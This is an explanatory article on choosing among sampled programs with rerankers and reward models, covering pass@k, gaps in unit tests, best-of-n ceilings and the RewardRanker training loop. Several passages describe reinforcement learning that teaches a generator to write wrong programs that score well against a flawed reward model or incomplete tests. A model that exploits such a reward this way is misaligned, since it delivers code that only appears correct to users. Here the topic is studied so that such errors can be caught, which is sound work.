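# Rerankers and reinforcement learning in code generation: choosing among sampled programs and catching what a reward model misses

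## Sampling several programs and choosing one

In code generation, a language model called the generator reads a description of a task and writes a program for it. The generator can write many programs for the same task, some right and some wrong. A second model, the reranker, scores each finished program for correctness, and the program with the highest score goes to the user. Engineers also use such scores to train the generator by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A scoring model used this way is called a reward model. Training against a flawed reward model can teach the generator to write wrong programs that score well, and a reranker with the same flaw will then pick them.

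### Why repeated tries differ

A language model writes a program one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. With greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, which gives one fixed program per problem, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn, and an early difference, such as using a set instead of a list, can change the rest of the program.

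The best sampling temperature depends on how many tries the model gets. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex models, reports that one 679-million-parameter model did best at a temperature of 0.2 with a single try and 0.8 with a hundred. A higher temperature makes the programs more varied, which helps when only one of the hundred has to work.

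The probability that a single sampled program is correct is pass@1. The probability that at least one of k samples is correct is pass@k, also known as coverage. If every try succeeds independently with probability p, coverage after N tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N,$$

the form that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses. Chen and colleagues print three example problems on which a 12-billion-parameter Codex succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, ten tries would lift the middle one to about 84%, and a hundred tries would lift the hardest to about 39%.

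In practice nobody knows p. Chen and colleagues therefore drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this estimate over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn without replacement from the n samples are all wrong. If three of ten samples are correct and k = 2, the fraction is 21/45, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The simpler formula uses the observed success rate of 0.3 and gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)² = 0.51, but the paper shows that this shortcut is biased.

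Coverage can be much higher than pass@1. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems in HumanEval, the paper's benchmark, with one sample. With a hundred samples per problem, it produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of them. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from GitHub. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of these with one attempt and 56% with 250. These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests. Someone who wants one program benefits from the extra samples only if there is a way to identify a correct one, a separate ability that Brown and colleagues call precision.

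### What unit tests establish

A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. A program that passes is correct on the inputs tested but may fail on others. HumanEval has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, so many inputs go untested.

Suppose a generator is asked for a program that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list `xs`, which contains at least two distinct numbers. It writes three one-line Python programs. In these programs, `set` removes duplicates and `[-2]` takes the second-to-last item.

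| Program | Code | Result on [4, 9, 1] | Result on [3, 3, 5] | Result on [3, 5, 5] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | `sorted(xs)[-2]` | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| C | `set(xs)[-2]` | crash | crash | crash |

Program A is correct. Program C crashes on every input because it tries to index a Python set, which Python doesn't allow, so any test will catch it. Program B sorts the list and takes the second-to-last item without removing duplicates, so on [3, 5, 5] it returns 5 instead of 3. B passes any test suite without duplicates, and also one whose only duplicate is in [3, 3, 5], because it fails only when the *largest* number occurs more than once.

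Real benchmarks have let similar mistakes through. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, describe a function that ChatGPT wrote to return the sorted, unique elements common to two lists. Its last step converted the sorted list into a set, which does not preserve order. The function passed every HumanEval test for the problem but failed on an input that Liu and colleagues added. They expanded the benchmark to an average of about 764 tests per problem, and the models' measured pass@k fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k.

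Programming contests, where ratings depend on the verdict, do better, but they still accept some wrong programs. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had a coding agent write new tests for 106 problems from the contest site AtCoder. The agent saw the problem statement and one reference solution, but none of the submissions it was auditing. A submission counted as wrong only if, on a legal input, its answer differed from one supported by independent accepted solutions. Of the 20,375 submissions that AtCoder's official tests had accepted, the agent found 589 (2.9%) that were wrong. Five agents together found 906, which is a lower bound on the true number.

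The share of wrong programs that pass the tests is called the false acceptance rate, or false-positive rate. Adding tests can lower this rate but not raise it, and *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that generated tests lowered it on 120 of 257 problems. But a new test may be wrong and reject correct programs. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that test suites written by language models accepted only 4% to 44% of correct solutions, and that about seven in ten suites asserted some incorrect behaviour. Tests in established datasets can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the test suites of CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, on solutions the dataset lists as correct, and some of these solutions failed on 35 of 122 problems. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had flaky tests, which can pass a program on one run and fail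 it on the next.

### Training a model to score programs

Often there are no tests to run, for example when someone typing in an editor wants a completion and has supplied only a comment. A learned scorer can still rate the program, because it uses the program's text and doesn't need to run it.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and an answer into a single score, as Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback. For chat models, the reward model is trained on pairs of answers and a person's choice between them. For code, a pair can consist of a correct and a wrong program for the same problem, labeled by test results.

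The standard loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If the scorer gives the correct program a score $s_c$ and the wrong one $s_w$, the model sets the probability that the correct one wins at $\sigma(s_c - s_w)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma(s_c - s_w).$$

Suppose that a scorer gives A a score of 1.2, B a score of 2.0 and C a score of −1.5. These numbers are invented, but B could plausibly score highest because it looks like the familiar idiom for "second-largest", and only the word "distinct" in the task rules it out. For A and C, the difference is 2.7 and the loss is about 0.07, so training on that pair would change the scorer very little. For A and B, the difference is −0.8 and the loss is about 1.17, so a training step on that pair would push A's score up and B's down. This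 correction requires pairs like A and B in the training data, and they may be missing if most pairs match a working program with one that crashes.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three would leave it unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore does not by itself mean that a program is probably correct, and B would still rank first in a batch that contained only B and C. Lambert describes an alternative, the outcome reward model, which learns from individual answers labelled correct or incorrect and outputs a probability of correctness. It can also be used for reranking.

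### Using the score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the generator is called the policy. It writes programs for a batch of problems, each program receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make programs with high rewards more likely.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the two algorithms that matter most here. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect, makes tokens that led to more than that more probable, and clips each update so that the policy stays near the version that wrote the batch. A separate penalty restrains drift over the whole run. Training maximises

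$$\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where r(x, y) is the reward for program y on problem x. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how much that costs.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use the additional network. The policy samples a group of programs for one problem, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each program's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The update makes programs with rewards above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. GRPO can include the same drift penalty, though many training runs for reasoning models now omit it.

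Most setups for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards don't use a learned reward model. For code, Lambert explains in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a program typically earns 1 if it passes all the unit tests and 0 otherwise, though some setups give partial credit for the share of tests passed. Because the reward depends on what the tests check, any gaps in the tests also affect what the policy learns.

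If programs A, B and C form one GRPO group, a test suite whose inputs never repeat their largest number gives them rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns these into about +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, so training reinforces B, which is wrong, as much as A, which is right. Adding the test [3, 5, 5] changes the values to +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. If the rewards are instead the made-up scores for the learned scorer, the values are +0.42, +0.96 and −1.38, and training reinforces B more than twice as much as A.

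### One scorer, two jobs

After training, the same scorer can work as a reranker. The simplest procedure is best-of-n, which samples n programs, scores them all, and submits the one with the highest score. Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, stresses that best-of-n leaves the generator unchanged, whereas rejection sampling generates and scores samples the same way but then fine-tunes the generator on the highest-scoring ones.

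If a reranker scores an incorrect program highest, one user gets a wrong program, but later batches of candidates are unaffected. If a reward model makes the same mistake, the policy learns to write more programs like that one, and later batches may contain few correct programs for a reranker to choose.

A reward model misses an error when it scores a wrong program above correct ones for the same problem. It misses the error in B, which scores 2.0 while the correct program A scores 1.2, but catches the error in C, which scores −1.5. If B had scored 1.1, this would not count as a miss and best-of-n would submit A, but GRPO would still reinforce B because its score would be above the group's mean. An all-or-nothing test suite gives both A and B a 1, so it cannot rank B above A, but the tie leaves the choice between them to chance.

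In *Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking*, Sorokin, Sedykh and Malykh (2025) use one scorer both to provide the reward during PPO and to choose among sampled programs. They write that this method, RewardRanker, addresses errors the reward model might overlook during PPO. If the scorer has the same weights in both uses, program B would score 2.0 both times, so any correction has to come from retraining the scorer or from another source of information.

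### Ways to rank the candidates

The method that needs the least compute uses the generator's own likelihood and picks the program with the highest average log-probability per token. A learned scorer, such as the Bradley-Terry model above, assigns each candidate a score. Test execution runs the candidates and favors those that pass the most tests, which a language model can write if none are supplied. A prompted judge is a general language model that is given the task and the program and classifies the program as correct or incorrect.

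Likelihood is a weak guide to which sampled program is correct. Chen and colleagues took a hundred samples per problem from Codex-S and chose the one with the highest average log-probability, which solved 44.5% of HumanEval. That was better than the 37.7% solved with one sample, but at least one of the hundred samples was correct for 77.5% of the problems. Choosing by likelihood can also do worse than greedy decoding. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested it on six open models writing Verilog, a language for describing circuits, in *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*. Picking by likelihood among ten samples gave 35.5% correct on average, while the same models' greedy outputs were correct about 41.8% of the time.

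Learned scorers select correct programs more often than random choice or likelihood does, at least when trained for the task. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) compared selection methods on ten candidates from a three-billion-parameter generator. Random choice picked a correct program 37.7% of the time, likelihood 39.7%, an earlier learned ranker called RankEF 45.2%, and a small language model trained as a judge 52.1%.

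According to Yang and colleagues, execution and judging fail in different ways. Tests consistently miss any behaviour they don't exercise. CodeT, for example, has a model write tests and groups candidates by their results, so it would put A and B in one group unless a test input repeated the largest number. A judge that reads the code could catch the missing `set`, but judges gave different verdicts on programs that behaved identically in every test.

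## How choosing the top-scored program works and where it stops helping

When software samples several programs and submits one, the probability of success is a product of two factors:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{a correct candidate exists}) \times P(\text{a correct one wins} \mid \text{one exists})$$

Coverage, the left-hand factor, rises with every extra sample, but the chance of picking correctly tends to fall because a larger batch also contains more wrong programs, a few of which will score well.

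### A random choice among accepted programs

The product is easiest to calculate for a scorer that only accepts or rejects, such as a test suite or a learned scorer with a cutoff. Suppose the software submits one accepted program at random, or submits nothing and fails if the scorer accepts none. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an exact formula for this rule. The formula uses the chance p that a sample is correct, the true acceptance rate t (the share of correct programs that the scorer accepts) and the false acceptance rate f.

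A sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. The scorer accepts it, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). So a share a/s of the accepted programs is correct, and a random pick among them is correct with that probability, however many there are. The chance that the scorer accepts at least one of N samples is 1 − (1 − s)^N. Multiplying the two gives

$$S = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1 - s)^N\right).$$

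The paper's own proof is longer, but it also works for a batch from several generators with different success rates. It gives each candidate a random arrival time u between 0 and 1, and treats the random pick as the accepted candidate that arrives first. A candidate arriving at time u is correct and is picked with probability a(1 − su)^(N−1), since the scorer must not have accepted any earlier arrival. Summing over the N candidates and integrating over u gives the same formula.

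If p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, then a = 0.27 and s = 0.41. The last column shows the effect of lowering f to 0.1.

| Samples | Coverage | Chance of picking correctly if a correct program exists | Success, f = 0.2 | Success, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 83% | 73% | 61% | 69% |
| 10 | 97% | 67% | 65.5% | 78% |
| No limit | 100% | 66% | 66% | 79% |

Going from five samples to ten adds 14 points of coverage but only about 4 points of success. After that there is almost nothing left to gain, because success cannot exceed a/s, the precision of the scorer's acceptances. This ceiling can also be written as

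$$\frac{a}{s} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{f}{t}},$$

so for a given problem it depends only on the ratio f/t. Halving f raises the ceiling from 66% to 79%, while raising t from 0.9 to a perfect 1 raises it only to 68%. When the scorer rejects a correct program, the generator can write another, but a wrong program that the scorer has accepted stays in the draw.

The same scorer has a much lower ceiling on a harder problem. If p is 0.05 instead of 0.3, with t and f unchanged, the ceiling is 19%, because there are many more wrong programs for the scorer to accept by mistake.

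With a single sample, the scorer in the table lowers the success rate below the generator's own 30%, because it sometimes rejects a correct program when there is no other to submit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* finds the same effect in public data from a 32-billion-parameter software agent working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues. The scorer there was a language model that read each patch and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. With one attempt per issue, submitting only patches rated at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

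Testing with only a few samples per problem can hide the ceiling on success. Suppose each sample is correct with probability p = 0.02, and a scorer accepts correct programs with probability t = 0.9 and wrong ones with probability f = 0.01. With five samples, success is 8.5%, against 8.7% for a scorer with the same t that never accepts a wrong program. With unlimited samples, the figures are 65% and 100%. With N samples, the gap between the two scorers is at most Nf(1 − p), so it stays small as long as Nf is small.

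Under this selection rule, sampling can stop at the first accepted program, because later accepted programs are no more likely to be correct. In a simulation on CodeContests problems, stopping there gave about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less compute. The formula assumes that samples for a given problem are independent of each other. Near-duplicate programs, which a generator often writes at low temperature, would break that assumption.

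### Weak generators and the cost of a wrong program

The idea of a ceiling predates the formula. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a weak model cannot always match a strong one by resampling until its code passes the tests, because more samples don't change the share of wrong programs among those that pass. If a strong model's accuracy on one try is higher than the weak model's accuracy among passing programs, the weak model cannot catch up, however many samples it draws.

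To check whether this happens, Stroebl and colleagues filtered programs with the original tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks. They then used the much larger test suites from Liu and colleagues to determine which programs were correct. They took at least 200 samples per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from models of varying strength. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong, and many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. For example, CodeGen-6B wrote a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted each of them to an integer. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

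*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* appears to report the opposite. On the same HumanEval samples, the false acceptance rate rises with the strength of the generator, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because the 2024 figure is the share of passing programs that are wrong, while the 2026 figure is the share of wrong programs that pass. The tests catch a smaller share of the strong model's mistakes, but it makes fewer of them. For example, if the strong model is right on 90% of its tries and the weak one on 10%, and the tests accept every correct program, then at the measured acceptance rates about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's.

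For learned scorers, much of this effect seems to come from the cutoff. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compared how 19 reward models scored wrong mathematics answers from an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At a fixed cutoff, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19 reward models. When the cutoff was set separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened under only 9, which is what chance would give. Anyone who changes the generator therefore has to measure the scorer's error rates again.

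Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong programs, since a subtle bug in deployed software can be worse than having no program. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they examined, even with free compute. This limit comes from the penalty and doesn't show that accuracy falls after a few samples. Without the penalty, extra attempts cannot lower the reward, because they matter only on problems where no program has passed yet.

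Even with a penalty for accepting a wrong program, the formula gives no finite best number of attempts above zero for a single problem. In the example with p = 0.3, each attempt produces an accepted correct program with probability 0.27 and an accepted wrong one with probability 0.14. If the penalty is less than about 1.9 times the value of a correct program, every further attempt raises the expected value, and if it is more, every attempt lowers it. A finite optimum appears when the problems are a mix of easy and hard ones. In a simplified model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of problems are easy, with an 87% success rate per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. After one rejection, the chance that the problem is easy drops from 58% to 17%, and after two it is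 3%. On a hard problem, 63% of accepted programs are wrong, so a third attempt lowers the expected value if the penalty for a wrong program equals the value of a correct one.

How quickly this happens varies by model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama models, it rose slowly, and the best number of attempts could be much higher. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

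### Uneven difficulty and persuasive wrong answers

Coverage also grows more slowly on real problem sets than an average success rate suggests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reuses samples released by Brown and colleagues for 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, with 10,000 samples per problem from each generator. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's success rate per try, averaged across the problems, is 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured success rates of the individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. The formula for S has the same weakness when used with averages, so it has to be applied to each problem separately and the results averaged.

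With enough samples, coverage on these problems reaches 98%, but majority voting, which submits the most common final answer, stays near 43%. One correct sample in thousands is enough for coverage, while voting succeeds only when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong answer. Drawing more samples makes the vote's result more stable without changing which answer is most common. CodeT's grouping is the nearest equivalent to majority voting for programs.

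Asking several judges doesn't necessarily help either. The paper used 100 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to each of the 500 questions in MATH-500, with verdicts from eight language models. Of the 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The paper compared one call to a random judge with a majority vote over nine calls. Because the ceiling depends on f/t, extra calls lower it whenever they increase f (the acceptance rate for wrong answers) by a larger factor than t (the rate for correct ones). On MATH-500, nine calls raised f from 50.7% to 53.4% and t from 93.1% to 95.5%, a slightly larger factor for f, and measured success hardly changed (between −0.3 and +0.1 points). On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fewer judges accepted the same wrong answers. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and success rose by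 1.2 points with four samples and by 4.8 points with 64.

On code, the bottleneck can be generating a correct program rather than choosing one. For CodeContests, the paper ran 80,403 programs from three generators, using the public example tests to score them and all the tests to determine which were correct. The public tests rarely accepted a wrong program, but no generator ever solved most of the problems. Success on held-out problems rose from about 3% with the fewest samples to 15% with 64 times as many, so more samples still helped.

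The best way to use a budget depends on the bottleneck. The paper's planner, SPLIT, estimates the error rates and the spread of difficulty from a small labelled pilot, typically 8 to 64 samples per problem. It then chooses the generators, the number of samples, and the number of judge calls or the cutoff that the formula predicts will do best. On problems outside the pilot, a version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting. Fixed rules such as "use the strongest model" each lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The pilot can't be run without labels, because it requires knowing which sampled programs are really correct.

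### The single highest score

Best-of-n doesn't draw at random among acceptable programs, and this changes the limit. For N samples with no tied scores, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives the probability of success as

$$P_N = N p\, \mathbb{E}_{Y}\left[H(Y)^{N-1}\right],$$

where Y is the score of a random correct program and H(Y) is the probability that a random candidate, right or wrong, scores no higher than Y. A given correct program wins if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower. As N grows, the winner comes from further and further up the range of scores. Success therefore approaches the precision at the very top of that range, and the quality of the scorer everywhere else stops mattering.

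An invented scorer with three possible scores makes the difference visible. Here p is again 0.3, and the table divides all samples by score.

| Score | Correct, share of all samples | Wrong, share of all samples | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 0.2% | 0.8% | 20% |
| High | 26.8% | 13.2% | 67% |
| Low | 3% | 56% | 5% |

If the software accepts every program with a high or extreme score, then t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, as before, and success levels off at 66%. If it takes the program with the highest score and breaks ties at random, success peaks at about 62% with eight samples, then falls to 48% with 50 and 37% with 100, and approaches 20% as the number of samples grows. Only about one wrong program in 90 gets an extreme score, but a batch of 100 samples will usually include at least one program with such a score, and four out of five of these programs are wrong. Program B in the second-largest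 example could be one of them.

Taking the top score can also do better than random choice. If the extreme programs in the table were 80% correct and everything else stayed about the same, the limit would be 80%, well above 66%. Which case applies has to be measured. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested Weaver, a method that merges many weak scorers into one. On MATH-500, Weaver's top-scored answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, against about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it was right about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. For the software agent on SWE-bench Verified, taking the highest-rated of 16 patches beat the best fixed cutoff by 4.4 points, so the patch scorer's top ratings were still useful among 16 patches. The data had only 22 attempts per issue and cannot show what would happen at 1,000.

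The top of the score range is also hard to measure because few samples fall there. Based on a pilot of six attempts per issue, the paper's formula overestimated success with 16 attempts by 2.4 points. When a bell curve replaced the measured extremes of the score distribution, its prediction was 7.4 points too low. A simple power-law fit to the pilot had a smaller average error than either version.

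### What the shape of the scorer's errors predicts

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) connects the two selection rules through the ROC curve, which plots t against f as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient. For the invented scorer, the strictest cutoff gives t = 0.007 and f = 0.011, and the next one gives t = 0.9 and f = 0.2. The limit of best-of-n has the same formula as the ceiling, except that the slope at the start of the curve replaces t/f. Here that slope is about 0.58, which gives the limit of 20%. As the cutoff becomes stricter, the accuracy of sampling until a program scores above it approaches the same limit. If the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, this rule is also at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples.

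Concavity also determines whether extra samples can lower accuracy. The ROC curve is concave if programs with higher scores are always at least as likely to be correct. Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracy of best-of-n then never falls as n grows. The invented scorer does not meet this condition, because extreme programs are less often correct than high-scoring ones. Even with a concave curve, accuracy can level off far below 100%.

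Common summary measures of a scorer are poor predictors of this limit. The gain from a second sample depends only on p and the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random correct program outscores a random wrong one, counting ties as half. The invented scorer has a fairly high area of about 0.85, and a second sample raises success from 30% to 44.5%, but its limit is below the 30% that the generator achieves without it.

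Dorner and colleagues warn that a scorer's results on small batches can't be reliably extrapolated to large ones. For any scorer whose limit is below 100%, and any batch size n, there are other scorers that match its accuracy as closely as desired up to n but have limits of 0% and 100%. They checked their theory by sampling and scoring 1,000 answers to each of a few grade-school mathematics questions from GSM8K. For one question, different scorers gave almost the same results up to three samples and then diverged. Over the full GSM8K test set, a 4-billion and a 32-billion-parameter scorer were equally good with few samples, but the larger one was better with many.

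### Choosing less greedily

A different line of theory asks how many samples best-of-n should use when the scorer's average error is known. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the regret, which is the shortfall in true quality compared with some better way of answering. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is

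$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}.$$

Here ε² is the average squared difference between the score and the true quality over the generator's samples, and C measures how rarely the generator produces the better answers. If the goal is to draw only correct programs, in the same proportions as the generator writes them, C is 1/p. The term C/N shrinks with more samples because the batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The square-root term grows because a larger batch reaches rarer answers, where the scorer can be badly wrong without adding much to the average error. The best N in this bound grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3).

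This is a worst-case result. Huang and colleagues prove that regret grows this way for some combinations of generator and scorer. Their proof uses answers so rare that only large batches contain them. A scorer with the same average error but a concave ROC curve would not cause a decline.

Accuracy does decline in practice. Huang and colleagues drew about 20,000 answers per question on GSM8K and other tasks, and used subsets of them to simulate batches of up to 8,192. When Phi-3-Mini generated the answers and OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, scored them, choosing the top-scored of 8,192 answers was 5.6% less accurate on GSM8K than taking a single sample. By Dorner and colleagues' theorem, OASST's ROC curve must be non-concave on at least some of these questions. With ARMO-RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the same procedure raised accuracy by 13.1%.

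Their remedy is to pick an answer at random, favoring higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. The method sets a baseline λ and gives each answer a weight of max(0, (score − λ)/β), choosing λ so that the weights average 1 over the batch. It then goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. An answer with an extreme score is more likely to be chosen, but many good answers together can have a higher chance. A larger β makes the choice depend less on the scores. The method's guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. On GSM8K, it turned the 5.6% loss with OASST into a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error of no change. With ARMO-RM it gained 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-n. The method is therefore mainly useful when the scorer is poor. The main tasks were mathematics and science questions and included no code.

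Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, study what happens when selection may move the distribution of outputs only a limited distance from the generator's own. They compare an imperfect scorer with a perfect one under the same limit. While the limit is tight, loosening it widens the gap, because the perfect scorer makes better use of the extra freedom. Once the limit is loose enough, the gap settles at

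$$(1 - p)\left(1 - \frac{p}{s}(t - f)\right).$$

With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, this is 34%, the gap between the 66% ceiling and 100%. The expression simplifies to 1 − a/s, so this different approach gives the same ceiling.

Reinforcement learning has a similar ceiling. Dorner and colleagues consider a reward of 1 for every output the scorer accepts and 0 for the rest, with a KL penalty. As the weight of the penalty shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the starting generator restricted to accepted outputs. In the worked example, that policy would write a correct program on its first try 66% of the time. The scorer would accept every program the policy writes, so using the same scorer and cutoff to choose among ten of them would leave success at 66%.

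## The RewardRanker method and its results

RewardRanker is meant to keep a scorer useful for ranking after the generator has adapted to it. The method runs the generator's new programs on tests, finds wrong ones that the scorer rated highly, and retrains the scorer on them. Two earlier rerankers, CodeRanker and LEVER, also learned from test results. Their papers are a useful standard of comparison because they report several measurements that Sorokin and colleagues leave out.

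### CodeRanker and LEVER

Inala, Wang and colleagues designed CodeRanker (*Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, 2022) for situations where running candidate programs is impractical. The user may have no tests, an unfinished project may not run, and generated code can delete files. CodeRanker therefore needs to run programs only to collect its training data.

For that data, Inala's team sampled 100 programs for each training task in APPS, a collection of contest and interview problems, then ran them on the tests and recorded how each one failed. A crash got one of ten labels, such as a type error or a timeout, and a wrong output got one of nine. In the second-largest example, program C would be labeled a type error, and program B's output an integer within ten of the right answer. CodeBERT, a 125-million-parameter model that reads code, then learned to predict these labels from the task and the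 program's text. Its score for a program is the probability it assigns to the label "correct". Rerankers trained only on the labels "correct" and "wrong" did worse, especially with small generators.

On HumanEval, CodeRanker chose among 100 Codex samples per problem and picked a correct program 32.3% of the time, against 26.3% for a random choice. At least one sample was correct for 88.4% of the problems, so the reranker closed about a tenth of the gap between random choice and this coverage. The share of chosen programs that ran without an error rose by more, from 77.0% to 86.6%, so CodeRanker was better at avoiding programs like C than those like B. On MBPP, with a sampling temperature of 0.2, it did slightly worse than a random choice (46.8% against 47.2%). Inala and colleagues attribute this to the small gap between random choice and coverage, but coverage was 70.0%, almost 23 points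 above random choice.

They also tested whether a reranker trained on one generator's mistakes can judge another's. Of the rerankers trained on a single generator's programs, the best for each generator was the one trained on its own programs, and the worst was trained on programs from a generator of a very different size. Training on data from all four generators worked best overall.

LEVER's scorer has more information to work with. Ni, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *LEVER*, trained a verifier that reads the task, the program and the result of running it, such as the type and value that a function returns. The verifier estimates the probability that the program is correct. LEVER multiplies this by the generator's own probability for the program, then adds up the products for all candidates that give the same result:

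$$R(y) = \sum_{y'\,:\,E(y') = E(y)} P_{\text{gen}}(y')\; P_{\text{ver}}(\text{correct} \mid y', E(y')),$$

where E(y) is the result of running program y. As with CodeT's groups, A and B pool their scores if no input exposes the difference between them.

With 100 Codex samples per MBPP problem, LEVER solved 68.9% of the problems, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points over three runs. Greedy decoding solved 62.0%. Removing the execution results from the verifier's input lowered the share of problems solved by 5.6 points.

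The verifier was good at rejecting obvious mistakes, but on three of the four datasets it was poor at telling the top-ranked programs apart. Ni and colleagues suspect that these programs look alike and return results of the same type and range. On [3, 5, 5], A and B both return an integer from the list, so the result does little to help the verifier distinguish them. When LEVER failed to put a correct program first, the most common reason was that the generator hadn't written one.

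LEVER has to run every candidate program on at least one input to choose among them. It doesn't need to know the expected output, but someone still has to supply the inputs and a safe place to run the code. Sorokin and colleagues set out to remove this limitation with RewardRanker, which uses tests during training but then chooses among programs without running them.

### The training loop

The team starts by fine-tuning the generator on 1.2 million examples, each with a problem statement and a solution. Half come from CodeContests and half from public solutions on Codeforces, a contest site. The examples average 1,500 tokens, and the team excludes any over 4,000.

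RewardRanker trains its scorer with a variant of the Bradley-Terry loss on 2 million triplets, each with a problem, a program that passed and a program that failed. Some of the pairs are random, and others match programs with the smallest Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. Two random programs usually differ in many ways unrelated to correctness. Program B is five deletions away from A, and C is eight, so the distance rule would pair A with B, and the scorer would have to learn that the missing `set` matters.

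People wrote the programs in these triplets. CodeContests contains correct and incorrect human submissions, according to the paper that introduced it, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). CodeRanker and LEVER were trained on model-written programs from the start. RewardRanker's scorer is first trained on such programs later in the loop, after it has already served as a reward model.

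PPO then trains the generator, using the scorer's output as the reward. The paper doesn't report the weight of the drift penalty or the number of training steps. The trained generator writes new solutions, which are checked against each task's tests. Sorokin and colleagues add the incorrect programs that the scorer ranked highly, called hard negatives, to the scorer's training set, where they produce a larger loss than failures the scorer already recognizes. They then retrain the scorer and train a new PPO model "from scratch", presumably starting from the fine-tuned generator rather than random weights. They say the cycle takes a lot of computation and report results after one repetition.

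PPO trains the generator, though readers can easily take the abstract's description of the method, "self-training reranker models using Proximal Policy Optimization", to mean that it trains the reranker. The reranker learns from the preference loss, and PPO affects it only because the PPO-trained generator produces some of its later training examples. The reward model and the reranker are the same network, so any correction of overlooked errors comes from its later version, which is trained using test results for more programs.

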